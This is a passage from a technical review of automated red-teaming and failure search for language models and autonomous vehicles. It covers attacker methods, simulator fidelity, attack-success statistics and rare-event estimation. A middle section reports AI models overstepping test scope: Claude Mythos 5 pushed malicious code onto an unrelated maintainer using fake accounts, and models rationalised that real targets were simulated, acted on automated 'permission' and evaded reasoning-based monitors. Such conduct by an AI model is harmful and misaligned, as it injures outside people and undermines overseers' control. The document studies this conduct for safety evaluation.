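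The hundredfold increase in prompts doesn't show that the prompts are more diverse. The wording-based diversity score was 0.84 for both methods, and Dang and colleagues calculated it on only one prompt per cell because comparing all the prompts would have taken too much computation. The 10,418 prompts could therefore include many near-copies. The published algorithm also files each rewritten prompt under its target cell without checking that the prompt belongs there.

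Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, do make this check, and they train attackers instead of only editing prompts. Their grid has 14 categories of harm and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Four attackers divide the styles among themselves, and every 400 training steps the program reassigns the styles according to which ones each attacker produces most. At each step an attacker receives a cell, with category c and style s, and earns the average over the target's replies of

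P(the reply belongs to c) × P(the prompt belongs to s) × harm score

A harmful reply in the wrong cell scores low, so an attacker can't rely on one prompt. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The QD-Score is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell, so its maximum is 154. The last column is the QD-Score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Cells filled | QD-Score | Harm score per filled cell |
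|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 | 0.52 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 | 0.72 |
| GFlowNet (samples in proportion to reward) | 74% | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 102.2 | 0.69 |

The new method filled more cells than the other trained attackers but didn't draw more harmful replies within those cells. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the REINFORCE and GFlowNet attackers trained without the grid later used to score them. The result doesn't seem to depend on one style judge. When Wang and colleagues had another model relabel the styles, the new method's score fell only to 96.2 and the GFlowNet's to 71.7. They did not test other lists of categories and styles.

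### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) needs no grid. It learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to the prompt's reward. If three prompts have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a pure maximiser writes only the first, while a GFlowNet writes them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time. In *Learning diverse attacks*, the reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = T(x)^(1/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ)

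Here T(x) is the judge's typical probability that the reply is toxic (a geometric mean over several replies), and p_ref(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the prompt. Training minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

where p(x) is the attacker's own probability of writing x and Z is a learned constant. This loss is zero for every prompt only if p(x) = R(x)/Z, which is exactly the proportional rule.

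The constant β controls how varied the attacker's prompts are. With β = 1, a prompt with T = 0.9 gets 1.5 times the weight of an equally natural one with T = 0.6. With β = 0.1, it gets 58 times the weight, and the attacker behaves almost like a maximiser. Because a good value of β was hard to find, the paper adds a second stage, in which a fresh copy of the attacker learns to imitate all the sufficiently good prompts from the first stage, weighting them equally. Against Gemma-2b-it, this raised the share of successful prompts from 11.57% to 85.16%. REINFORCE reached 98.45% on the same target, but the second-stage prompts also worked on the ten other models, with success rates between 23% and 77% depending on the model.

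An attacker's success rate and the variety of its prompts can increase together. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen et al., 2026) applied the two stages to an attacker that had learned only from example attacks. Its success rate against Gemma 3 4B rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between its prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

However, a GFlowNet spreads its attempts over prompts, regardless of which weakness they trigger. If 1,000 phrasings trigger one weakness and 10 trigger another, all with the same reward, the attacker will make 99% of its attempts on the first weakness. This may partly explain why Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet attackers still settle on a few easily found types of attack.

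Their remedy is to repair the target during the search. At intervals, the program trains the target to refuse the prompts found so far and restarts the attacker from scratch. Prompts that exploit the old weaknesses then earn little reward, so the attacker has to find new ones. Yun and colleagues compared this attacker with a plain GFlowNet by testing each on a target that had learned to refuse the other's prompts. The new attacker succeeded 31.28% of the time and the plain GFlowNet 0.07%. Repairing the target added only 6% to the training time.

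Wei and colleagues instead rely on their minimum requirements for diversity and coverage. With both requirements, their method found 47 vulnerabilities in six threat categories. Without the coverage requirement, it found 44 in only two categories, and without the diversity requirement, it found 39 in four. A developer who compared only the totals of 47 and 44 would not notice the loss of four categories. The coverage requirement is coarse, though, because a category counts as covered after a single failure.

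### 1,000 hits in 4 cells or 60 hits in 60

Imagine an archive with 100 cells and two searches that each send 10,000 prompts.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 1,000 | 60 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 0.6% |
| Cells with a hit | 4 | 60 |
| Hits per filled cell | 250 | 1 |

Search A's success rate is about 17 times search B's, but B covers 15 times as many cells. If the failures in each cell have a different cause, the developer would have 4 things to repair after A and 60 after B. But B's 60 prompts could all work for the same reason, such as extreme length, in which case B would have found only one cause and A might have found four.

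B's hits are also less reliable. If B spreads its prompts evenly, each cell receives 100 of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 would produce at least one false alarm in about 39 of the 100 cells, even if the target never failed. A tester should therefore send B's 60 prompts again and have a person read the replies. For A, a few false alarms among 250 hits in a cell make little difference.

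### What a full archive leaves out

Some archives count a cell as filled even if its best prompt hardly causes a failure, so a search can fill much of its archive without finding many failures. In one comparison in *Manifold of Failure* (2026), the attack method PAIR filled 395 of 625 cells, but only 73 of them had a failure score above 0.5. MAP-Elites filled 227 cells, and 146 of them scored above 0.5.

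The few cells that a search misses can also contain the worst failures. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, simulated a grid of 576 cells, where they knew the severity of each cell's worst failure, and repaired every cell that the search had reached. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining failure was still 62% as severe as the worst one at the start. They also prove that the share of covered cells can't, on its own, limit the severity of the worst remaining failure, since a missed cell may always be the worst one. If every attack lies within a distance r of a tested one, and severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the worst failure has a severity of at most ε + L × r, where ε is the worst severity among the tested attacks. Nobody has a way to measure distance between open-ended texts that would make this limit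 usable.

Choosing the cells in advance leaves an even larger gap, because a kind of failure that nobody thought of has no cell. The 14 categories that Wang and colleagues use don't include an agent that deletes the wrong folder, or a model that answers an English question in Russian. A search could fill all 154 cells without recording either. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a similar limit in a Capital One search that learns which combinations of harmful requests and known tactics to try. The search more than doubled the success rate of random combinations, but its successes fell into categories that the source dataset already documented.

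*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by their text during the search instead of using a fixed grid, so groups can form that nobody planned. But grouping by text can still split failures with the same cause across several groups or put failures with different causes in one group.

### Grouping failures by cause

The most direct way to find out whether failures share a cause is to make one repair and see which of them disappear. A tester could do this in four steps:

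1. Sort the saved failures into groups by suspected cause.
2. Make one change that should remove one of these causes. If the change involves training, use only half of the group for it.
3. Run all the saved failures again, several times each because replies vary, together with a set of harmless requests.
4. Search again from scratch.

If one group disappears and the others remain, its members probably shared a cause. If only part of the group disappears, it probably contained failures with at least two causes. If nearly all the failures disappear, the model may simply be refusing more, which will show up as refusals of the harmless requests. The new search is meant to find rewordings that still cause failures after the repair.

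Shihab and Afrin tested a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution to a maths problem. Their search looked for edits that made a correct solution wrong but raised its overall score. It found 44, spread over ten of the 25 cells in their grid, but these edits raised the score mainly in one way, by padding the solution. They added plausible checking steps after the wrong answer, and these steps scored well enough to raise the average. For example, if a solution has four steps that average 0.6, adding four steps with a score of 0.9 raises the average to 0.75.

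But extra steps can't raise the lowest score. When Shihab and Afrin scored each solution by its lowest step score instead of the average, a new search found one successful edit, down from 44. On harder problems, the same change reduced the number only from 41 to 19, although the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020. Those 19 edits must have at least one cause other than padding.

Retraining the model on the successful edits also reduced the 44 to one. In a separate comparison, retraining on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well as retraining on the diverse archive. That makes sense if most of the attacks share a cause, because a few examples are enough and variety adds little.

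Retraining a model gives weaker evidence about what caused a failure than changing a single component does. In a driving simulator, an engineer can replay a crash with the sensor noise switched off and everything else unchanged. If the crash disappears, the noise was part of the cause. Retraining a language model can change its replies to any prompt, so a failure may disappear for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. Changing a scoring rule, removing a tool or deleting one line of the system prompt is closer to replaying the crash without the noise.

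## Whether failures found in testing occur in the deployed system

Repairing a failure is worthwhile only if the real system has it. A simulated car may hit a simulated pedestrian because the simulator draws pedestrians badly, and repairing that failure does not make real roads safer. Similarly, a language model tested without its usual filters may produce a harmful reply that no customer would see.

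### When a simulator is good enough

A test's fidelity is how closely it matches real use, and the fidelity it needs depends on its purpose. Corso and colleagues define validation as ensuring that a system fulfils its intended purpose in its operational environment. For failure search, a simulator is therefore good enough if the system fails in it where the real system would fail. Crude graphics don't matter when the planner under test receives only a list of objects, but they could invalidate a test of a camera-based detector. A fake bank interface that answers instantly can be used to test whether an agent pays the wrong person, but not what the agent does when a payment times out.

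Each simulated test has one of four outcomes:

| | Real system fails | Real system doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| Passes in simulation | Miss | Confirmed pass |

Replaying the failures that a search has found fills in only the top row, so it measures false alarms but not misses. Suppose a search runs 10,000 scenarios, 100 of them fail, and replays on the real system confirm 90 of the failures. If the real system would also fail in 1% of the 9,900 scenarios that passed, the search has missed 99 failures, more than it found. Testers can look for these misses by replaying a sample of the scenarios that passed. But if the simulator leaves out the cause altogether, such as black ice or a customer who pastes in a whole spreadsheet, the misses show up only in field data.

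### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) replayed simulated failures and passes with a real car. They scanned a test site in California, built a copy of it in a simulator, and used the same open-source driving software, Apollo, in both. In their scene, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as a failure if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

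About 2% of the 1,294 simulated tests failed. Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of the tests on the track, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road, for a total of 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Pass, but close to failing tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, surrounded by other passes | 2 | 5 | 0 |

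The simulator was clearly informative, since 62.5% of the runs were unsafe when the simulated test had failed and 6.7% when it had passed. Both failures were real, because each of the two failing tests produced at least two unsafe runs on the track, but neither happened every time. The three safe runs in the top row were therefore not false alarms. A tester who had run each test only once could have dismissed both failures. Language models' replies also vary, so a tester who tries a prompt only once could dismiss a real failure too.

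There is much less evidence on misses. Five safe runs in the bottom row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 45%. In the one miss, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres. That simulated distance was larger than the 5.45 metres in one of the bottom-row tests, so a comfortable margin in simulation did not guarantee a safe run with the real car.

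To measure how much the simulation differed from the track tests, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the pedestrian timings from the track. They compared the car's paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two paths in position or timing. The real and simulated paths differed by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight slope imprecisely. The researchers concluded that the simulator was accurate enough to find failures but not to support guarantees about the real car.

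This kind of check takes a lot of work. Eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day on about 25 runs. Rerunning failures in a second simulator takes much less, and a failure that appears in both is less likely to come from a quirk of one program's graphics or physics. But both simulators may leave out the same things.

The counts from Fremont and colleagues are also several years old and cover one scene. Newer work has tended to approach the gap between simulation and reality in other ways. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, reason formally about how well simulated and real outcomes agree, and call this a first step towards statistically defensible claims. Zhu, Philipp and Howar (2025), in *Leveraging Triggering Conditions for Efficient Scenario-Based Testing of Automated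 Vehicles*, tested a virtual driving system in simulation.

Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, worked in the opposite direction, from the road to the simulator. Her program automatically reconstructs scenes from real test drives in which the automated system disengaged and a person took over. This can help to find misses, because if the simulated car easily drives through a scene that gave the real car trouble, the simulator lacks something. The program starts from the car's own list of detected objects, so it first has to add objects that the car failed to detect and remove any that weren't there.

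### The July 2026 incident and its replay

Language-model testers can't deliberately repeat an attack on a real person to see whether a simulated failure was genuine. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally got a real-world result while measuring hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), models went beyond the permitted scope on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

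In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means and began looking for software that the target might download. It chose a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It then submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody accepted the code, and AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

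Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run for AISI under different conditions.

| | July incident | October replay |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Real | None; a language model wrote the tools' responses |
| Starting point | Beginning of the challenge | Just before the model submitted the malicious code |
| Description of the maintainer | The model's own notes used words such as "persona" and "sim" | Neutral wording, with up to 16 clarifications |
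| Length | Until the model ran out of tokens | Up to 50 turns |
| Hacking safeguards | Off | Off |

The notes come from compaction, a process in which a model summarises its earlier work when its context fills up. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue from there. The clarifications suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. (They counted preparing an attack as continuing it.)

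The replay therefore reproduced the failure and showed that the misleading words in the notes were not enough to explain it. It can't measure how often the failure would occur in a fresh run, because it starts one step before the malicious submission, when the plan is already in the notes. In the original test, 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained no out-of-scope action.

Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped at the same point and asked the models about the situation. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they gave such answers. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behavior was clear in just three models. Asking a model what it considers harmful takes much less compute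 than running an agent for 50 turns, but these results suggest that the answers are a poor predictor of what the agent will do.

### The tested model and the product

tbreak reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to the incident by pointing out that the test conditions didn't match their products. That is a reasonable point about failure rates. In a related study, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the safeguards in OpenAI's product would probably have blocked much of the behaviour they observed. But a test without safeguards shows what the model might do when the safeguards fail, so developers need results from tests with and without them.

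The wording of the instructions matters too. Souly and colleagues placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking challenges with a list of permitted targets. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most, it attacked targets that weren't on the list in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49. If only the deployed product's instructions contain such a sentence, most of the failures found in testing will be false alarms. If only the test's instructions contain it, testing will miss most of the product's failures. A product that retrieves documents can also fail because of a document that the test never included.

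A failure may also disappear when testers switch to another model. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on the same 100 simulated challenges, each of which allowed an attack like the one in July. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping earlier |
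|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Results from one model version poorly predict results from the next. The rate rose across OpenAI's three models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, but fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Attack prompts also transfer unevenly between models. The near-identical prompts from the REINFORCE attacker described earlier worked on one of ten other models, while *ASTPrompter*'s results depended mainly on the attacker.

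Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have zeros in the table, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped on ethical grounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles. Such obstacles also affected Mythos 5, which sometimes stopped when it couldn't create an email account. The simulator determines how hard these obstacles are, so GPT-5.5 might go further in a deployment where they are easier to overcome. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of context before reaching the turn limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

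### Simulated users and tools

In these challenges, another language model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the computer by writing the output that each command might have produced. Such a simulator can respond to anything the tested model tries, but it makes mistakes that a computer wouldn't. Souly and colleagues therefore gave it small programs for calculations it got wrong, such as file fingerprints, and let it rewrite a response when the tested model noticed an error. GPT-6 Astra still found real errors, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out), and claimed to find others that the researchers couldn't.

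OpenAI has made simulated tools look much more realistic. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that improvements to the simulator raised its score from 11.6% to 49.5% in a comparison of real and simulated runs, where 50% means that the two are indistinguishable. However, a simulation that looks real could still be inadequate for failure search. For example, a plausible simulated file system could lack the one locked folder that would lead an agent to do something destructive.

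Simulated users may also respond differently from real ones. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, an instruction to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. A human supervisor would probably have refused, so the test may overestimate the risk for an agent that someone is watching. The test may be quite realistic for an agent that runs unattended overnight, since the reply is the default in a widely used testing framework and real unattended agents may get something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so more realistic replies to such requests would not have changed their results.

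### Models that recognise a test

A language model can reason about whether it is being tested and act on its conclusion, without anyone having planned this. Ordinary driving software doesn't work out that it is in a simulator and then drive more carefully. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to. Artificial images may change what the perception software detects, but they are as likely to make the car's performance look worse as better.

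Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two beliefs that bias a test in opposite directions. A model may attack if it believes its surroundings are simulated, because it expects nobody to get hurt, and this produces false alarms. If it believes someone is testing its alignment (whether it acts as intended), it may behave better than it would in deployment, so the test misses failures.

Some models often believe that their tool results are fabricated or that they are in an alignment test. In the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the July replay. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards.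 Newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test far more often and attacked far less.

Anthropic and AISI interpret this last pattern differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. The low attack rates are consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them would require a test that the newer models don't recognise, and such a test gets harder to build as models improve.

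The July incident is a strong argument against discarding test runs in which a model says that its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said this about a real person. Its justifications were also poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a planted character in 90% of its answers, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 types of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewards conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they couldn't test this because they had no access to the training process.

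Other models have made the same mistake or been led into it. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, although the work was real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar case in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the test.

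AISI's researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. That seems right, though some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks could well be false alarms, given the rate of 89%. Good behaviour deserves much less weight when the model suspects it is in an alignment test.

### Replaying real traffic, staged release and monitoring

Building a test from real conversations can make it harder for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes past conversations with earlier models, has the new model write new replies, and checks them for undesirable behaviour. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI registered predictions of how often 20 types of such behaviour would occur and compared them with real traffic after release. The predictions were more accurate than those based on deliberately difficult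 conversations, and the measured rate of test awareness was much closer to the rate in real use than it was in traditional tests.

The Daily Pac reports that such predictions are off by an average factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's own traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, the public collection of conversations. If a behaviour's actual rate is once in 10,000 conversations, an error of 1.75 would put the predicted rate at about once in 5,700 or once in 17,500. That is accurate enough to notice a tenfold increase before release, and outside auditors could do nearly as well with public data.

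Replaying traffic works less well for rare failures. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000. The messages in the sample are also replies to an older model, and they can't include attacks invented later. Agents are the hardest case because their next step depends on what their tools return. The OpenAI paper calls realistic tool responses a central challenge.

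A staged release avoids most of these problems by giving the actual product to a small share of users first. This limits the harm while developers watch for failures, but it slows the search for rare ones. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day and fails in one out of a million conversations. At full release, the failure occurs about ten times a day. With 1% of users, it occurs about once every ten days, so a week-long trial has about a 50% chance of missing it. Early users may also differ from later ones and may not include attackers.

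Both staged release and full release depend on monitoring, which also misses failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests, and found three. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. A later search of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review and found no further cases of similar severity.

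A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning is especially likely to miss failures like the July incident. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning described its actions as legitimate. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team discovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. This signal doesn't depend on the model's account of what it is doing, though in this case it appeared as much as three days after the activity began.

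Testers can use failures found by monitoring to improve the simulator, as Zhu does with disengagements. The 100 challenges in AISI's study were based on a handful of real incidents, and they exposed the same kind of attack in five models besides Mythos 5.

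## Why search results are not probabilities of failure, and how to estimate those

Even when a failure found by search also occurs in the deployed system, the search doesn't show whether it happens every day or once in a century. But red-teaming results are reported as percentages, so a reader could easily mistake a 30% attack success rate for a 30% risk.

In their tests of the runway detector, Moss and colleagues measure how well a search finds failures by R_fail, the share of search points at which the detector failed. They separately estimate the failure probability, p_fail, which weights each failure by how often an aircraft approaches at that angle and distance. Their model of normal approaches has an average angle of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, so a runway missed at 6 degrees counts fully towards R_fail but adds almost nothing to p_fail. The attack success rate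 (ASR) is the red-teaming equivalent of R_fail.

### What an attack success rate measures

Suppose a red team tries each of 200 harmful requests up to 50 times and gets at least one flagged reply for 60 of them. The attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat such figures as estimates and ask what quantity they estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. If 65% of the patients in a drug trial survive, for example, the estimand is the survival rate over a stated number of years among all the patients the drug is meant for.

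For red-teaming, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- s, the true criterion for whether a reply counts as a failure
- D, a distribution over the goals that attackers pursue
- C, the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and can do

The judge stands in for s, and the list of requests for D. The quantity testers estimate also depends on how they combine several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

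The list of requests is rarely a random sample from any population. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's rules would forbid. They found that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, might violate it in seven, and clearly would not in two. Even a perfect list would cover only what attackers want, so it would not represent most users, who aren't attackers.

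The number of attempts can affect ASR more than the choice of attack does. One study reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B for its own method and 31% for GCG, an established attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request. But GCG got one reply per request, while the new method got 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and succeeded if the best-scoring reply was harmful. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

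They also tried resampling without a jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B the 160 plain requests, sampled 50 replies to each at a high temperature (a setting that makes the choice of words more random), and got at least one flagged reply for 83% of them. The original comparison had reported 31% with one reply per plain request and 88% for its best jailbreak. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but resampling alone seems to account for much of what a sophisticated jailbreak appears to achieve.

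Judge errors also distort comparisons between models, even when the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, two models might each give harmful replies half the time, and a judge might classify 80% of each model's replies correctly. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%.

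The 30% is the share of requests on a particular list for which a particular judge flagged at least one of up to 50 replies. This figure is useful for checking whether a new version of the model does better with the same list, judge and number of tries. It doesn't measure how often users send similar requests.

### A million queries a day

The probability that a randomly chosen query leads to a failure is

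P(fail) = Σ p(x) × r(x)

where p(x) is the share of queries that consist of x, and r(x) is the probability that a sampled reply to x is a failure. With one attempt per prompt, an ASR is the average of r over the attacker's prompts. It leaves out p.

The table compares two inputs to a service that receives a million queries a day.

| | Attack prompt | Common phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of queries | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 |
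| Chance of failure each time | 60% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Arrivals per day | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| Failures per day | 0.0006 | 1 |

The attack prompt causes one failure every four and a half years, while the common phrasing causes one a day. A red-teamer who tries each 100 times will see about 60 failures from the attack prompt and, with 99% probability, none from the common phrasing. If the developer fixes only what the red-teamer found, nearly all the failures will continue.

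Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make the same criticism of optimisation in general. Optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and it can miss others because it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck on a local optimum.

The figure of 0.0006 holds only while the attack stays obscure, because a published attack can quickly become common. The calculation also counts all failures equally, but a failure caused by the attack may well do more harm than other failures.

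### Random sampling and the rule of three

The simplest valid method is to draw N queries at random from real traffic and run each once. If k of them fail, the estimated probability of failure is k/N.

Often k is zero. If the true failure probability is μ, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent draws is (1 − μ)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives μ ≈ 3/N, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So after N draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from the same calculation.

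A sample of 3,000 queries with no failures thus puts the failure rate below one in 1,000. At a million queries a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. Showing that there is less than one a day takes a sample of three million queries with no failures.

The draws must be independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about. Three thousand replies to 30 prompts contain only 30 draws of the input. If a fixed attacker fails 3,000 times, the rule gives an upper limit on that attacker's success rate. It doesn't apply to users' queries or to an attacker who learns between attempts. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, the limit rises to about 3.3/N.

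Estimating a failure rate takes far more data than putting an upper bound on it. If k of N samples fail and the true failure probability is μ, the relative standard error of the estimate k/N is about 1/√(Nμ), so an error of 10% requires around 100 observed failures. For a failure probability of one in a billion, that means 10^11 samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that the direct estimate for an event this rare will almost certainly be zero with any realistic number of samples.

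### Importance sampling in driving and aviation

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, called the proposal, under which failures are common. It then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change:

P(fail) ≈ (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) × 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and each xᵢ drawn from q

The delivery van from an earlier section drove in heavy rain for 2% of its hours on the road but in half of its test runs, so each rain failure in testing gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. In 100,000 test runs, 50,000 are in rain and about 50 of those fail. The estimate is therefore 50 × 0.04 / 100,000, or one failure in 50,000 runs, which matches the van's true rate on the road.

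The method is unbiased only if q gives some probability to every failing input that p allows. If the test runs had left out fog, reweighting them could not have accounted for the failures that occur in fog.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) applies the method to a version of the pedestrian crossing from the adaptive stress testing (AST) experiments. The disturbances are again the pedestrian's movements and the sensor errors, now over 100 time steps. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for its steps, which makes long runs difficult. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of the 100 steps, the run's weight is almost 14,000. Delecki and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose q from the current state, using simulated runs that ended in or near failure.

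They compared this with plain sampling and with an older method that uses the same q in every state. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the table gives the average error over ten trials.

| System | Failure probability | Failures expected in 50,000 plain runs | Plain sampling | Same q in every state | q depends on the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 0.000059 | 3.0 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
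| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.000022 | 1.1 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.000066 | 3.3 | 74% | 113% | 9% |
| Pendulum balanced upright | 0.000020 | 1.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |

The true values are estimated from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 200 failures, which gives an uncertainty of 7%. This comparison therefore could not show an error lower than the last method's 6%.

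The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The older method learned to push it in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The estimates also barely varied between trials, so a tester who repeated the estimate ten times to check it would have found close agreement on about half the true value.

Moss and colleagues reduce the number of runs in another way, by testing the real detector at a few points, fitting a statistical model that predicts where it fails, and calculating the weighted estimate on that model. The calculation takes little compute because the test has only two parameters, which a grid of 500 by 500 points can cover. In 2023 they reported that this work was supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of the machine-learning parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

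### Rare inputs and rare replies

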